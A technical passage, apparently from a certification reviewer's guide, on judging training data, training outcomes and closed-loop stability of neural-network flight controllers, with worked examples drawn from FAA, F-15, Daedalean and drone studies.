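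The same test shows how the method could mislead a reviewer. A collision-avoidance system matters most when another aircraft is 300 feet and 8 seconds away. If nobody had recorded such encounters, a domain derived from the records would leave them out and the data would appear complete, because any data set largely covers a domain drawn around its own points. A derived domain is worth comparing with one that engineers have written independently, but it cannot replace the engineers' domain. Christensen and colleagues similarly describe the result as showing where data are dense, not which conditions are safe.

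Results also worsen with more variables. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the test points outside an artificial domain with five variables and 1,000 anchors. Setting the threshold from held-back records instead led it to reject at least 93% of outside points across three artificial domains, including one with five variables. Reviewers should ask how the team chose the threshold and whether the data contain repeated records, because duplicates distort the spacing from which the method calculates its widths.

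### Measuring coverage and accounting for gaps

A cruder measure needs no bumps or thresholds. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues applied it to a system from the Swiss company Daedalean in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), which the FAA published. The system's network uses camera images to estimate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. The network does not control the aircraft, but the calculation would be the same for one that did.

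Engineers divide the range of each continuous variable into n equal intervals. With m such variables, this cuts the domain into nᵐ cells, and each discrete variable, such as season, multiplies the number of cells by the number of values it can take. Then

coverage ratio = cells with at least one example ÷ all cells

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the ratio for the position variables, using the training and validation data together. They divided each variable into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 cells. About 700 of these contained data, a coverage of 70%.

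The percentage of cells filled means little without the size of the cells. With one interval per variable, there is only one cell, and a single image gives 100% coverage. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the percentage for every number of intervals from 1 to 10. Reviewers also need the number of examples in each cell, because a filled cell may hold one example or a thousand.

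The empty cells mostly corresponded to flight situations too dangerous for collecting data. The thinly covered areas included approaches that were both steep and well off the centreline, and positions very close to the runway at a large angle to it. The team also found gaps in the other variables and did not treat them all alike:

- Images with the sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon were scarce. The team considered this harmless because the sun affects the camera in practically the same way at 70 degrees and at 90.
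- There were no runways that were both very long and very narrow, but few of those exist.
- There were no runways wider than 50 metres and no desert backgrounds, and the team said it must collect both.
- Bad weather needed more training data.

They concluded that the data were "not complete enough". Yet the system had performed well in flight tests in Florida, over 18 approaches that were mostly of the kind the data already covered. Good performance in the air is therefore weak evidence that the data are complete.

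The list is a good model for reviewers because it gives a reason and a decision for each gap. Engineers can fill a gap, explain why it does no harm, or remove the missing conditions from the operating domain and ensure the controller is off when they occur. Gaps in data from dangerous conditions usually have to be filled with altered or simulated data. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest both, but their coverage figures don't include the extra examples or account for the risk that these differ from real ones.

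They plotted many of the variables in pairs, and pairs can hide missing combinations. Take a controller that must handle flaps up or down, landing gear up or down, and an elevator that is healthy or jammed. There are eight combinations, and suppose the data contain four:

| Flaps | Gear | Elevator |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | healthy |
| up | down | jammed |
| down | up | jammed |
| down | down | healthy |

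Half the combinations of settings are missing from the table, including a landing with flaps down, gear down and a jammed elevator. Plots of two variables at a time would not show these gaps, because every pair of settings appears somewhere in the table.

A training set can contain many examples and still miss some of the conditions the controller will face. Mackall and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which the number of examples equals the number of weights divided by the allowed error. For an error of 1%, that means 100 examples per weight, or 18,000 for a network with 180 weights. A team could meet that target using only examples from cruise, which would leave the other phases of flight uncovered.

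Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose two indicators from FAA research. One of them, S², is a single figure meant to show whether training data cover a model's operating range. The research had dealt only with a case much simpler than a flight controller; they say it was limited to a single neuron without an activation function, the nonlinear part.

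### Representative data can leave out the failure

Data are complete if they cover the domain, and representative if they also match how often conditions occur in service. Balduzzi and colleagues call representativeness the stronger requirement, which is true in principle because data that match the full distribution include everything in it. However, a representative sample of a finite number of flights can still leave much of the domain uncovered.

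Suppose an elevator jams on one flight in 100,000, and a team records 10,000 flights chosen at random. The expected number of jams in the data is 0.1, and the chance of recording none is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

A fair sample therefore has about a 90% chance of containing no example of the failure that may have justified the neural controller. With ten times as many flights, the chance would still be 37%. Engineers have to add such cases deliberately, and the training data will then no longer match normal service.

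How often each condition occurs matters when the team reports performance. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) ask applicants to list all the external conditions the system may meet and the expected proportion of each. Durand and colleagues want the test data to include rare cases, weighted by how likely they are. Both papers come from Xwing, an autonomous flight company, and concern perception.

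Weighting gives a fair average, but it almost removes the rare case from view. Imagine 1,000 tests, of which 100 have a jammed elevator. The average command error is 0.1 degrees in the normal tests and 3 degrees in the others. The plain average is 0.39 degrees, which overstates the error to expect on a typical flight. Weighting the jam at one in 100,000 gives

0.99999 × 0.1 + 0.00001 × 3 ≈ 0.10003 degrees

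This controller would meet a requirement of 0.2 degrees on the weighted average error, even though it misses by 3 degrees whenever the elevator jams. It is better to set separate limits for separate conditions. Gariel and colleagues suggest maximum error rates for specific situations. They would accept weaker performance only in situations that are both rare and less dangerous, which excludes a jammed elevator because the danger is not reduced.

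### Checking values and labels

Data can cover every cell and still be wrong. The F-15 training data came from wind-tunnel measurements, which exist only at selected combinations of speed and angle, called knots. Mackall and colleagues recommend checking how the data interpolate between knots, to find gaps, and checking the trained network at points between them, to find unexpected jumps. For this they use sensitivity analysis, which calculates how fast the output changes as an input changes, and how fast that rate changes. They also advise checking the whole boundary of the domain, or a sufficient sample of it, and not just its corners and midpoints.

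Their report prints a small part of the training data, which makes a good exercise. At Mach 0.2, with one flow angle held at −4 degrees, a coefficient takes these values as the other angle increases:

| Angle (degrees) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × 1,000 | 0 | 0.371 | 0.930 | −1.758 | −4.445 | −5.766 | −7.087 | −5.062 |

On this scale, the coefficient rises by about 0.19 per degree from 0 to 5 degrees, then falls by about 1.08 per degree from 5 to 10 degrees. The change at 5 degrees might be a real aerodynamic effect or a bad measurement. Calculating the slopes only locates the change, so an engineer has to check the wind-tunnel record to find out which it is.

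Three of the table's eight entries seem to come from interpolation and add no information about the aircraft. The value at 2 degrees lies on the straight line between the values at 0 and 5, the value at 7.5 is the average of those at 5 and 10, and the value at 12.5 is the average of those at 10 and 15. Counting these three as measurements would make the data look denser than they are.

In imitation learning, each example also has a label, the command that the teacher gave. A small record-keeping mistake can corrupt every label. With the toy autopilot's gain of 0.5, the errors run 2, 1, 0.5 and the commands 1, 0.5, 0.25. Suppose a timing fault shifts the log by one row, so that each command appears beside the following error. The error-command pairs become (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the network learns a gain of 1, twice the correct one. Its training loss is zero and the coverage hasn't changed.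 Comparing a few logged commands with commands calculated directly from the teacher would expose the fault.

Reference data outside the training set need the same attention. On Daedalean's second test flight, the system gave slightly inaccurate guidance because the runway database contained incorrect data.

Durand and colleagues recommend version control for the data and the labels, with a record of every change. Teams add examples of cases where a model fails, correct labels and remove data from sensors they no longer use. Without a record of these changes, a reviewer can't establish which data produced the network used in flight.

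### Keeping the test data independent

A test measures how a network handles new conditions only if the test data differ from the training data. This is hard to achieve with flight recordings because consecutive records are nearly identical. A computer that logs 50 times a second produces 180,000 records an hour. If a team shuffles them and sets aside 20% at random for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test record are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test records have at least one near-copy in the training data, recorded a fiftieth of a second earlier or later. The runway-sign study also shuffled its images and had a related weakness.

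Gariel and colleagues therefore ask for test data from separate flights at least, and would prefer an independent party to collect them. Durand and colleagues give the final test set to a quality or certification team and keep it from the developers. For a controller, separate flights may not be enough, because two flights by the same aircraft on the same calm afternoon cover much the same conditions. Withholding whole conditions from training, such as one loading of the aircraft or one position of a jammed surface, is a harder test of what the network does between the cases it has seen.

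The F-15 test set loses independence in a different way. Mackall and colleagues ask for a test set independent of the training data, but most of their sample test points lie midway between training angles, and the values there are close to the average of the two neighbouring training values. At 3.5 degrees the printed value is 0.650 on the scale used above, and the average of its neighbours at 2 and 5 degrees is 0.6505. The match is looser at 17.5 degrees, where the printed value is −6.080 and the average is −6.0745, a difference too large to be rounding error. A possible explanation is that the detailed simulation they used for both sets largely interpolates its own tables. The test is sound if the network's job is to reproduce those tables, but it can't show whether the real aircraft behaves differently between the measured points.

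### When the data come from a simulator

Most of these checks assume a set of examples with correct answers, which reinforcement learning does not have. Its data depend on the simulator, the starting states of the simulated flights, and the policy, which is the controller's rule for choosing commands at that stage of training.

The simulator computes the aircraft's response to each command, so an error in its physics becomes an error in the data. In the toy loop, where one degree of elevator moves the nose by one degree, the best gain is 1 because it removes the whole error in a single reading. On a real aircraft, the elevator's effect grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. If the simulator is correct at 100 knots but ignores this growth, the true effect at 150 knots is 2.25 times the simulated one. With a gain of 1, each reading then multiplies the error by 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so an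 error of 2 degrees becomes −2.5, then 3.1, then −3.9.

If a simulator is inaccurate at 150 knots, thousands of simulated training flights at that speed would all be wrong in the same way. A coverage ratio would show no gap there, the controller would have a perfect score on those flights, and more simulation would only add more wrong examples. Durand and colleagues ask for flight tests to validate any simulator used to produce training data. The validation has to cover the same conditions as the training, because a simulator that matches real flight at 100 knots may still be wrong at 150.

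Engineers often protect against such errors by varying the simulator during training. If the elevator's effect ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, a gain of 1 fails in part of that range, but a gain of 0.67 leaves at most two thirds of the error after each reading anywhere in it. The lower gain corrects errors more slowly at the speed where the original simulator was right. Varying the simulator protects the aircraft only if the true value lies within the chosen range, so the reviewer has to check that range against flight data.

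Starting states also limit what the data cover. Suppose every simulated flight begins with a pitch error of 3 degrees or less. Once the policy has learned a gain of 0.5, an initial error of 3 degrees shrinks to 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 and so on, so only two of the first 20 readings exceed 1 degree. A million such readings would contain no recovery from a 10-degree upset, unless an earlier, less trained version of the controller had let the error grow that large.

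The policy narrows its own training data as it improves. Reviewers should ask for the distribution of starting states, including injected faults and gusts, and for a coverage ratio of the states the controller visited. They should ask for that ratio at each stage of training, since the early stages may account for most of the unusual states. They also need the exact version of the simulator, because nobody can regenerate the data without it.

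### How close together the examples must be

A coverage ratio shows whether a cell contains an example, but not how far the command may be wrong elsewhere in the cell. Under some conditions, engineers can calculate a limit on this error using a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change for each unit of distance between two inputs. For the toy autopilot with a fixed gain of 0.5, the constant is 0.5, because the command changes by half a degree for each degree of pitch error.

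Let f(x) be the correct command at input x, g(x) the network's command, and p the nearest training point, at a distance d. The error at x can't exceed the sum of three parts:

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(p)| + |g(p) − f(p)| + |f(p) − f(x)|

The first part is the change in the network's output between p and x, which is at most its Lipschitz constant times d. The last is the change in the correct command, which is at most the target's constant times d. The middle part is the error at the training point. Therefore

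error at x ≤ error at p + (target's constant + network's constant) × d

Consider four input variables, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with training points on a regular grid. The network's error is at most 0.1 degrees at the grid points, and the two constants add up to 5 degrees per unit of distance. With a spacing of 0.1 there are 11 values per variable and 11⁴ = 14,641 points. The worst place is the centre of a cell, whose distance from the nearest corner is half the cell's diagonal:

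d = ½ × 0.1 × √4 = 0.1

The error is then at most 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6 degrees. Halving the spacing to 0.05 takes 21⁴ = 194,481 points, about 13 times as many, and lowers the limit to 0.35 degrees. A limit of 0.2 degrees requires a spacing of 0.02 and nearly 6.8 million points. More data cannot bring the limit below 0.1 degrees, the error at the training points.

The calculation also detects the missing landing data. If all the examples have flaps up (0), then every input with flaps down (1) is at least one unit from the nearest example. With the same constants, the guaranteed error bound for those inputs is at least 5.1 degrees. That is too large to be a useful guarantee, but it correctly indicates the gap in the data.

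Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, used Lipschitz constants to bound the output and error of polynomial networks for all possible inputs, without testing every combination. These networks, whose basic functions were polynomials, replaced lookup tables in flight control. At the time, the FAA was qualifying a software tool built on these methods.

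The method suits lookup tables because engineers can calculate one of the constants and bound the other. If the original software interpolates linearly between table entries, they can calculate the target's steepest slope from the entries. They can also calculate an upper limit on the network's steepest slope from its weights, but a simple calculation often gives a value well above the true one, which leaves the guarantee valid but loose.

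When the target function is the correct response for a real aircraft, its Lipschitz constant is partly an assumption. Engineers can estimate it from the steepest slope between neighbouring examples, but the function may be steeper where they have no examples. For example, an aircraft's response can change abruptly over a small range of angles near a stall, where collecting dense flight-test data is dangerous. The problem is harder in reinforcement learning, which provides no correct command to compare with at any point.

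More variables make the requirement impractical very quickly. Keeping the same error at the training points and the same constants gives these figures:

| Variables | Spacing | Training points | Largest distance | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 14,641 | 0.10 | 0.60° |
| 4 | 0.05 | 194,481 | 0.05 | 0.35° |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,771,561 | 0.12 | 0.71° |
| 8 | 0.1 | 214,358,881 | 0.14 | 0.81° |

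Each added variable multiplies the number of points by 11, and the limit still gets worse because the centre of a cell moves further from its corners. With eight variables, engineers would need 16 values of each, or about 4.3 billion points, to recover the 0.6-degree limit. A wind tunnel that delivered one measurement a second would take 136 years to cover them. More efficient arrangements than a grid exist, but the number of points they need also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many controllers use recent readings as well as the current one, and every past reading adds another set of variables.

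The bound fails if the correct command jumps. Suppose a protection function adds 4 degrees of nose-down elevator when the angle of attack passes a limit. Two inputs on either side of the limit can be arbitrarily close and their commands will still differ by 4 degrees, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The jump can be detected in data because the estimated constant grows as the examples get closer together, from 40 degrees per unit at a spacing of 0.1 to 400 at a spacing of 0.01.

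A network with smooth neurons can't reproduce the jump either. Its output has to pass continuously from one command to the other, so somewhere near the limit it must be wrong by about 2 degrees or more, however much data it has. If engineers know exactly where the jump is, they can split the domain there, train a separate network for each side and apply the bound to each. Ordinary code then switches between the networks, and reviewers can trace and test that code in the usual way.

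## Judging whether training ended in an adequate solution

Complete data with correct labels don't guarantee a good controller, because the result also depends on the network's initial weights, how training proceeds and when it stops. A low loss doesn't guarantee one either, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still steer the aircraft badly.

### How the starting point decides the result

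Take a loss that depends on a single weight x:

E(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x

slope = 4x³ − 4x + 0.3

At x = 0 the slope is 0.3, so gradient descent moves left. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step goes to −0.015, and later steps lead to the global minimum near x = −1.036, where E ≈ −1.305. At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.2, so descent moves right, first to 0.56 and eventually to the local minimum near x = 0.960, where E ≈ −0.706. The ridge between the two minima peaks at x ≈ 0.075. If the starting weight is set by a random seed and distributed uniformly from −1.5 to 1.5, about 47% of runs start to the right of the ridge and end at the worse minimum.

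Jacklin and colleagues used a similar one-parameter curve to argue that the starting point determines which minimum the learning reaches. They add that networks for control often have more parameters than the controlled system has degrees of freedom, and that many locally optimal solutions usually exist when this happens. A system restarted in flight may therefore settle on a different solution, because it cannot always start from the same point. Even if designers stored a fixed set of starting weights, the aircraft's condition and its measurements would still differ after each restart, and so would the shape of the loss.

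A team training on the ground can reduce this risk by repeating the run with different random seeds. In the example, the chance that ten independent runs all end in the worse valley is 0.47^10, or about 1 in 2,000. A controller that restarts its learning in flight has time for only one attempt.

In *Control on Landscapes with Local Minima and Flat Regions* (2008), Ishihara and Ben-Menahem simulated how a controlled system behaves when its network gets stuck in a local minimum. The network had one weight, and the system's state was a single number. When the target changed, the weight settled in a local minimum near 2 and the system never reached the new target. Adding random noise to the weight, in proportion to the remaining error, moved it out of the local minimum, and the error then disappeared.

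They also found that learning can get stuck without a local minimum. A common type of neuron uses the logistic function, which levels off for large inputs. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.000045 at an input of 10, so learning is some 5,500 times slower at 10. In a test with 20 random starts, adding noise freed every run that had entered the local minimum, but two others drifted away across a flat region. Increasing the learning rate as the weight grew dealt with flat regions but not local minima, and combining this with noise dealt with both. The accompanying proof is weaker than the simulation because it shows only that the errors stay bounded on average if the conventional feedback gain is high enough, not that the weight reaches the global minimum.

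### What changes in larger networks

Many minima of a larger network implement the same controller. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes the position in weight space but not the output. A layer of 20 neurons allows 20! arrangements, or about 2.4 × 10^18, all with equal loss. A reviewer therefore learns little from comparing the weights of two training runs, and it is better to compare the commands the two networks produce.

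One-weight pictures also exaggerate the danger of local minima because they show only one direction. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. With 180 weights there are 180 independent directions, and a point where the slope is zero in all of them will often curve downwards in at least one. This is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, but it agrees with the common experience that large networks reach similarly low losses from different seeds.

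For very wide networks, mathematicians have proved convergence. The argument starts from models that are linear in their weights, such as the toy autopilot with a flap input. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples and η the learning rate. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, each step of gradient descent gives

new e = (I − ηK) e

where I is the identity matrix and K is a matrix recording how much a correction for one example changes the output for another. The errors shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of K lies between 0 and 2/η. (The eigenvalues are the factors by which K stretches certain directions.) With one cruise example and one landing example, each with a pitch error of 1 degree, K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues of 0.38 and 2.62. At a learning rate of 0.5, one component of the error keeps 81% of its size at each step and the other keeps 31% with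 its sign reversed. Both vanish, whatever the starting weights.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights move. But if a network is wide enough, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays almost constant and the linear argument carries over. The proofs assume that:

- the network is far wider than it needs to be to represent the answer
- the data set is finite and does not change during training
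- no two examples have the same inputs
- the starting weights are random and suitably scaled, and the steps are small

Flight controllers can fail several of these conditions. Without a flap input, for example, the autopilot's cruise and landing examples can have identical inputs but different target outputs, in which case the loss can't reach zero. Flight networks also tend to be small so that they run quickly and engineers can analyse them, but the widths the proofs require can grow as a high power of the number of training examples. Even a loss of zero would describe only the network's fit to the training examples.

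Applicants may also cite a universal approximation theorem as evidence. It shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as required. Suitable weights therefore exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find them.

### Why reinforcement learning has weaker guarantees

Reinforcement learning breaks the second condition, because the data change as the policy improves. Many methods also train the network that estimates future reward on targets computed from its own estimates. Suppose the estimated value is w in state A and 2w in state B, the only transitions in the data go from A to B, and the reward is always zero. The correct value of w is 0. If the method discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9, each update moves w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With a learning rate of 0.1,

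new w = w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

The estimate therefore grows by 8% at every update, moving further from the correct answer. Enough examples of what follows B would correct it, so convergence depends on which states the training visits. Existing convergence guarantees mostly cover simple cases, such as small tables of states or linear systems with quadratic costs.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to judge whether a solution is optimal. Engineers put the goal and the constraints into a reward formula, and even when training succeeds, it may be unclear which optimum that formula represents. A thruster controller that maximises its reward may still burn more propellant than necessary. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* that reinforcement learning still has "much to prove" about optimality. Some researchers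 argue that the reward defines a better objective than classical theory does. Izzo and colleagues accept this only for systems dominated by uncertainty, where methods based on optimal control theory perform poorly.

### When training should stop

A poor stopping rule can make a training run fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Mackall and colleagues describe an attempt to train the aerodynamic network for the research F-15 with the software's default settings, which ended training when the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001. The software reported success after only 100 iterations. The correct outputs were so small that the error was below the threshold even though the network had not learned them.

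In the same report, the eight coefficients at Mach 0.2 discussed earlier lie between −0.0071 and 0.0009. A network that always outputs zero has a sum of squared errors of 0.00013 on them, well below the threshold. The reviewer should therefore compare any error threshold with the error of a network that has learned nothing.

Mackall and colleagues go through several stopping rules, and each needs a different check:

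- Stop when the slope of the loss is nearly zero. This depends on the units. In the first training step of the toy autopilot, the slope was −2.4 with angles in degrees. In radians it is −0.0007, so a threshold of 0.001 would stop training before it began.
- Stop when the slope is small relative to the loss and the weights. This removes the problem with units, but rounding errors can interfere when the loss approaches zero.
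- Stop when the weights hardly change from one step to the next. This rule also ends a run that is stuck, so engineers have to check the slope afterwards.
- Stop after a fixed number of steps. Training in flight needs such a limit because time is short, but reaching it is no evidence of a minimum.

Some search algorithms fail even on a problem with a single minimum. Mackall and colleagues show three methods on Rosenbrock's function, whose only minimum lies in a narrow, curved valley. One method reaches the minimum, another takes ever shorter steps and stops far from it, and the third suddenly diverges. The first two would produce loss plots that flatten out and look much the same.

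None of these rules can distinguish a local minimum from the global one. In the example above, the loss at x = 0.960 has zero slope and curves upwards, just as it does at the global minimum. Many teams now stop training when the error on separate validation data stops improving, which may happen before training reaches any minimum. This is often sensible because it limits overfitting, but the validation data can no longer serve as an independent test, since they influenced the choice of network.

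### Accurate networks that fail in the loop

The best evidence that a low error is not enough to show that a network is adequate comes from two sets of experiments by the same team. In both, a numerical solver calculated the best possible commands from many random starting states, and networks learned to imitate those commands. Because the team knew the correct commands, it could measure each network's accuracy and then test whether the network stabilised the system.

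Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, used a simulated fluid-like system with 64 state variables and two controls that is unstable without control. They trained networks on 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 trajectories and ran ten trials at each size, each with new random trajectories and new starting weights. They measured the error at 66,060 test points and simulated the controlled system 100 times, starting from the edge of the training conditions.

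More accurate networks were more stable on average, but some very accurate ones still failed. One followed the optimal path closely for about 15 units of time and then became unstable. These networks had roughly 6,000 weights, while 128 trajectories would supply about 21,000 examples if they were as long as the test trajectories. The experiments were therefore well outside the range of the theorems for very wide networks.

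The second set included a small fixed-wing drone. In *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022), the controller has to bring the drone to a commanded altitude and course at 20 metres per second. The drone may start up to 150 metres too high or too low, at any heading or bank angle, with its nose pointing anywhere from straight down to straight up. The team trained controllers on 32, 64, 128 or 256 trajectories, again with ten trials for each size, and ran 100 simulations of each controller.

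Most of the standard networks, including well-trained ones, did not stabilise the drone at its target. Often the closed loop had an equilibrium, a state where the drone could settle, far from the commanded one. In one simulation, the drone followed the optimal path closely, then suddenly lost stability and eventually settled in the wrong steady state. An aircraft with this fault might hold the wrong altitude indefinitely, without any oscillation to warn the crew.

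A variant of the toy autopilot shows one way this can happen. Suppose the aircraft is unstable, so that an uncorrected pitch error grows by 20% before the next reading. The teacher's gain is 0.5, which gives

next error = 1.2 × error − 0.5 × error = 0.7 × error

Suppose the network copies the teacher exactly for errors above 0.4 degrees, but has a gain of only 0.1 for errors below 0.2 degrees, with a straight line joining the two parts. Its command is never wrong by more than 0.08 degrees. Over errors from −10 to 10 degrees, it is wrong by an average of 0.0016 degrees, compared with a largest command of 5 degrees.

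Near the target, however, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 at each reading. A disturbance of 0.1 degrees grows to 0.11, 0.121 and so on, until the aircraft settles about 0.23 degrees from its target. The fault barely raises the average command error because it affects only a small part of the range. Stability at the target depends on the slope of the command there, which the loss doesn't measure. The offset is harmless in this example, but the drone had many interacting variables and its offsets were much larger.

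The largest command error is more informative than the average. Since the teacher leaves 70% of each pitch error, a network whose command is never wrong by more than δ gives

size of next error ≤ 0.7 × size of error + δ

In the long run, the error cannot remain above δ/0.3. For δ = 0.08 the limit is 0.27 degrees, which agrees with the 0.23 found above. In their 2021 paper, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove more generally that if the optimal controller is stable and the network's largest error is small enough, a vehicle that starts near the target ends up within a distance of it proportional to that error. However, nobody can measure the largest error from a finite number of test points, because a narrow faulty region between them may go unnoticed.

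### Building stability at the target into the network

As a remedy, the same team combined the network with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller that multiplies the deviation from the target by fixed gains. Engineers calculate these gains from a linear model of the aircraft near the target, so the LQR works well there but may fail further away, where the aircraft no longer behaves linearly.

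The simplest combination adds the network's output to the LQR command and subtracts the value that the network gives at the target. For the toy autopilot, with pitch error e and network N, this is

command = 0.5e + N(e) − N(0)

The command is now zero when the error is zero, so the target is always an equilibrium. It may still be unstable, because N can change the slope. The 2022 design therefore removes the network's slope at the target as well:

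command = 0.5e + N(e) − N(0) − N′(0) × e

A badly trained network might compute N(e) = 0.1 + 0.3 tanh(2e), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. At the target, its value is 0.1 and its slope is 0.6. The formula subtracts both, which leaves a gain of exactly 0.5 near the target. This gain doesn't depend on the network's weights, so small errors shrink at the same rate as under the teacher.

The guarantee does not cover larger errors. At e = 1 degree, the same formula gives a command of 0.19 degrees. On the unstable aircraft, the next error is 1.2 − 0.19 = 1.01 degrees, so the error grows. This is why Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues claim only local stability. The guarantee also depends on the linear model used to calculate the LQR gains. If damage changes the aircraft enough, those gains may no longer stabilise it.

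In the fluid-like system, all the controllers that combined an LQR with the newer network designs stabilised every simulated trajectory, even after training on little data. On the drone, which was harder to control, the combined controllers did clearly better than standard networks and recovered from some states that the LQR alone could not. They still had some difficulty over the full range of starting conditions. Local stability is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but it leaves most of the operating domain untested. The team has not explained why apparently accurate networks fail, so reviewers do not yet have an accuracy figure they can treat as safe.

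### Bad flights behind a good average

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually report the mean return, the total reward per simulated flight averaged over many flights. Suppose 99 flights score −100 and one scores −5,000. The mean is −149, the same as for a controller that scores −149 on every flight.

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard looked for persistent solutions, in which the system stays away from its target for the whole simulation. These include periodic orbits, which repeat for ever. The researchers studied two standard test problems, swinging a pendulum up and balancing it, and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks with small networks and with short formulas, which some engineers prefer because people can read them. They used an evolutionary search,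 rather than random sampling, to find the starting states with the worst results.

They also changed the simulator's integration method, the rule by which it calculates the next state from the current one. The physical pendulum stays the same, so a sound controller should score about the same. These are the mean returns for the pendulum, where values closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Integration method used in training | Alternative method, same time step |
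|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned by gradient descent | −207 | −604 |

The deep network and the earlier formula are almost equal in the first column, which is where a developer would normally compare them. With the alternative method, the formula's mean return is about five times worse. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the formula has periodic orbits under that method, so from some starting states the pendulum never balances. The formula tuned by gradient descent has such an orbit even in the simulator used for training.

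In the original simulator, the worst total reward found in the search over starting states was −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps for one of the team's own formulas. The reward at each step is minus the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, with small deductions for speed and effort. A pendulum hanging motionless would lose π² ≈ 9.8696 per step, so the total matches a controller that leaves it hanging for the whole run. The worst totals found over the same number of steps were −926.8 for the small network and −426.4 for the deep one.

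Deep networks did better in the cart problem too, but not always. The team proved that the deep network has periodic orbits there, though these were small wobbles around the balanced position. With half the original time step and a different integration method, the search found a starting point from which the same network accumulated almost 400,000 penalty points over 2,000 steps. The search ignored the usual rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track, so the penalty could keep building up.

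A pendulum is far simpler than an aircraft, so these results can't establish how often flight controllers have similar faults. But they do give reviewers a reason to be careful with the plausible argument that a short formula must be safer than the network it replaces because people can read it. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters, but a handful of controllers on two problems is weak evidence for a general rule.

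### What to request from the developer

The first request is for results from several seeds, including the worst. The drone experiments are a useful example because they show ten separate trials for each amount of data. But the team changed the data and the starting weights together, so the spread in results doesn't show which of them mattered. A developer can separate the two effects by first changing only the seed and then drawing new data.

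Training from ten random seeds will usually expose a common fault but not a rare one. If a fraction p of runs produces a bad controller, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 20% and ten runs, that chance is 11%. If p = 5%, a developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad controller.

Developers may object that only one network will fly, so the others are irrelevant. But the failure rate among the others affects how much a passed test is worth. Suppose 30% of seeds give a bad controller, and the acceptance test catches 90% of bad controllers and passes every good one. The chance that a controller which has passed is nevertheless bad is

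(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If only 1% of seeds are bad, the same test leaves a chance of 0.1%. The spread also indicates what to expect when the developer retrains the network for an update.

The developer should explain the stopping rule and supply the full record of the training and validation loss. If the rule uses a threshold, the developer should show why it is small enough for this controller's outputs. If the rule limits the number of steps, the developer can train the network further and show that the closed-loop results hardly change.

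Where engineers can calculate the best possible performance, they should compare the network with it. In the drone study, the cost of one simulated flight was 0.95% above the optimum with a combined controller and 36.44% above it with the LQR alone. The comparison is especially useful for reinforcement learning, since Izzo and colleagues note that several successful spacecraft studies measured how far their controllers fell short of the optimum. Failures should be reported alongside costs. The 2021 experiments left unstable networks out of the cost results because these can accumulate infinite cost, so a low average cost may describe only the networks that worked. If nobody can calculate an optimum, the best available conventional controller is a reasonable substitute.

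Acceptance should depend on closed-loop criteria that the developer fixes before training. For an altitude controller, these might be the settling time, the largest overshoot and the greatest final error from any start in the operating domain. The developer should find the actual equilibrium and check its stability, run simulations from the edges of the domain, and search for starting states that the controller handles badly. Repeating these tests with a smaller time step and another integration method takes little extra work and can expose a controller that has adapted to its simulator. Formal methods can prove some of these properties for whole ranges of states.

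Finally, the reviewer needs a record that lets someone else repeat the chosen training run. It should contain the seed, data, code, simulator, settings and versions of all software libraries. Using the same seed may not reproduce the run exactly, because computers round their results and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and thousands of training steps can magnify such differences. If an exact repeat is impossible, the developer should show that repeated runs meet the same closed-loop criteria, and keep the original weights under configuration control.

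### The bias from submitting only the best seed

Choosing the best of several networks is sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it as an independent measurement.

Suppose ten networks trained from different seeds all have a true average error of 1 degree, and each test result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The lowest of the ten results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the network with that result appears to have an error of about 0.85 degrees. With 100 seeds, the lowest result would be about 0.75 degrees. That network is no better than the others, and a fresh test of it would give about 1 degree.

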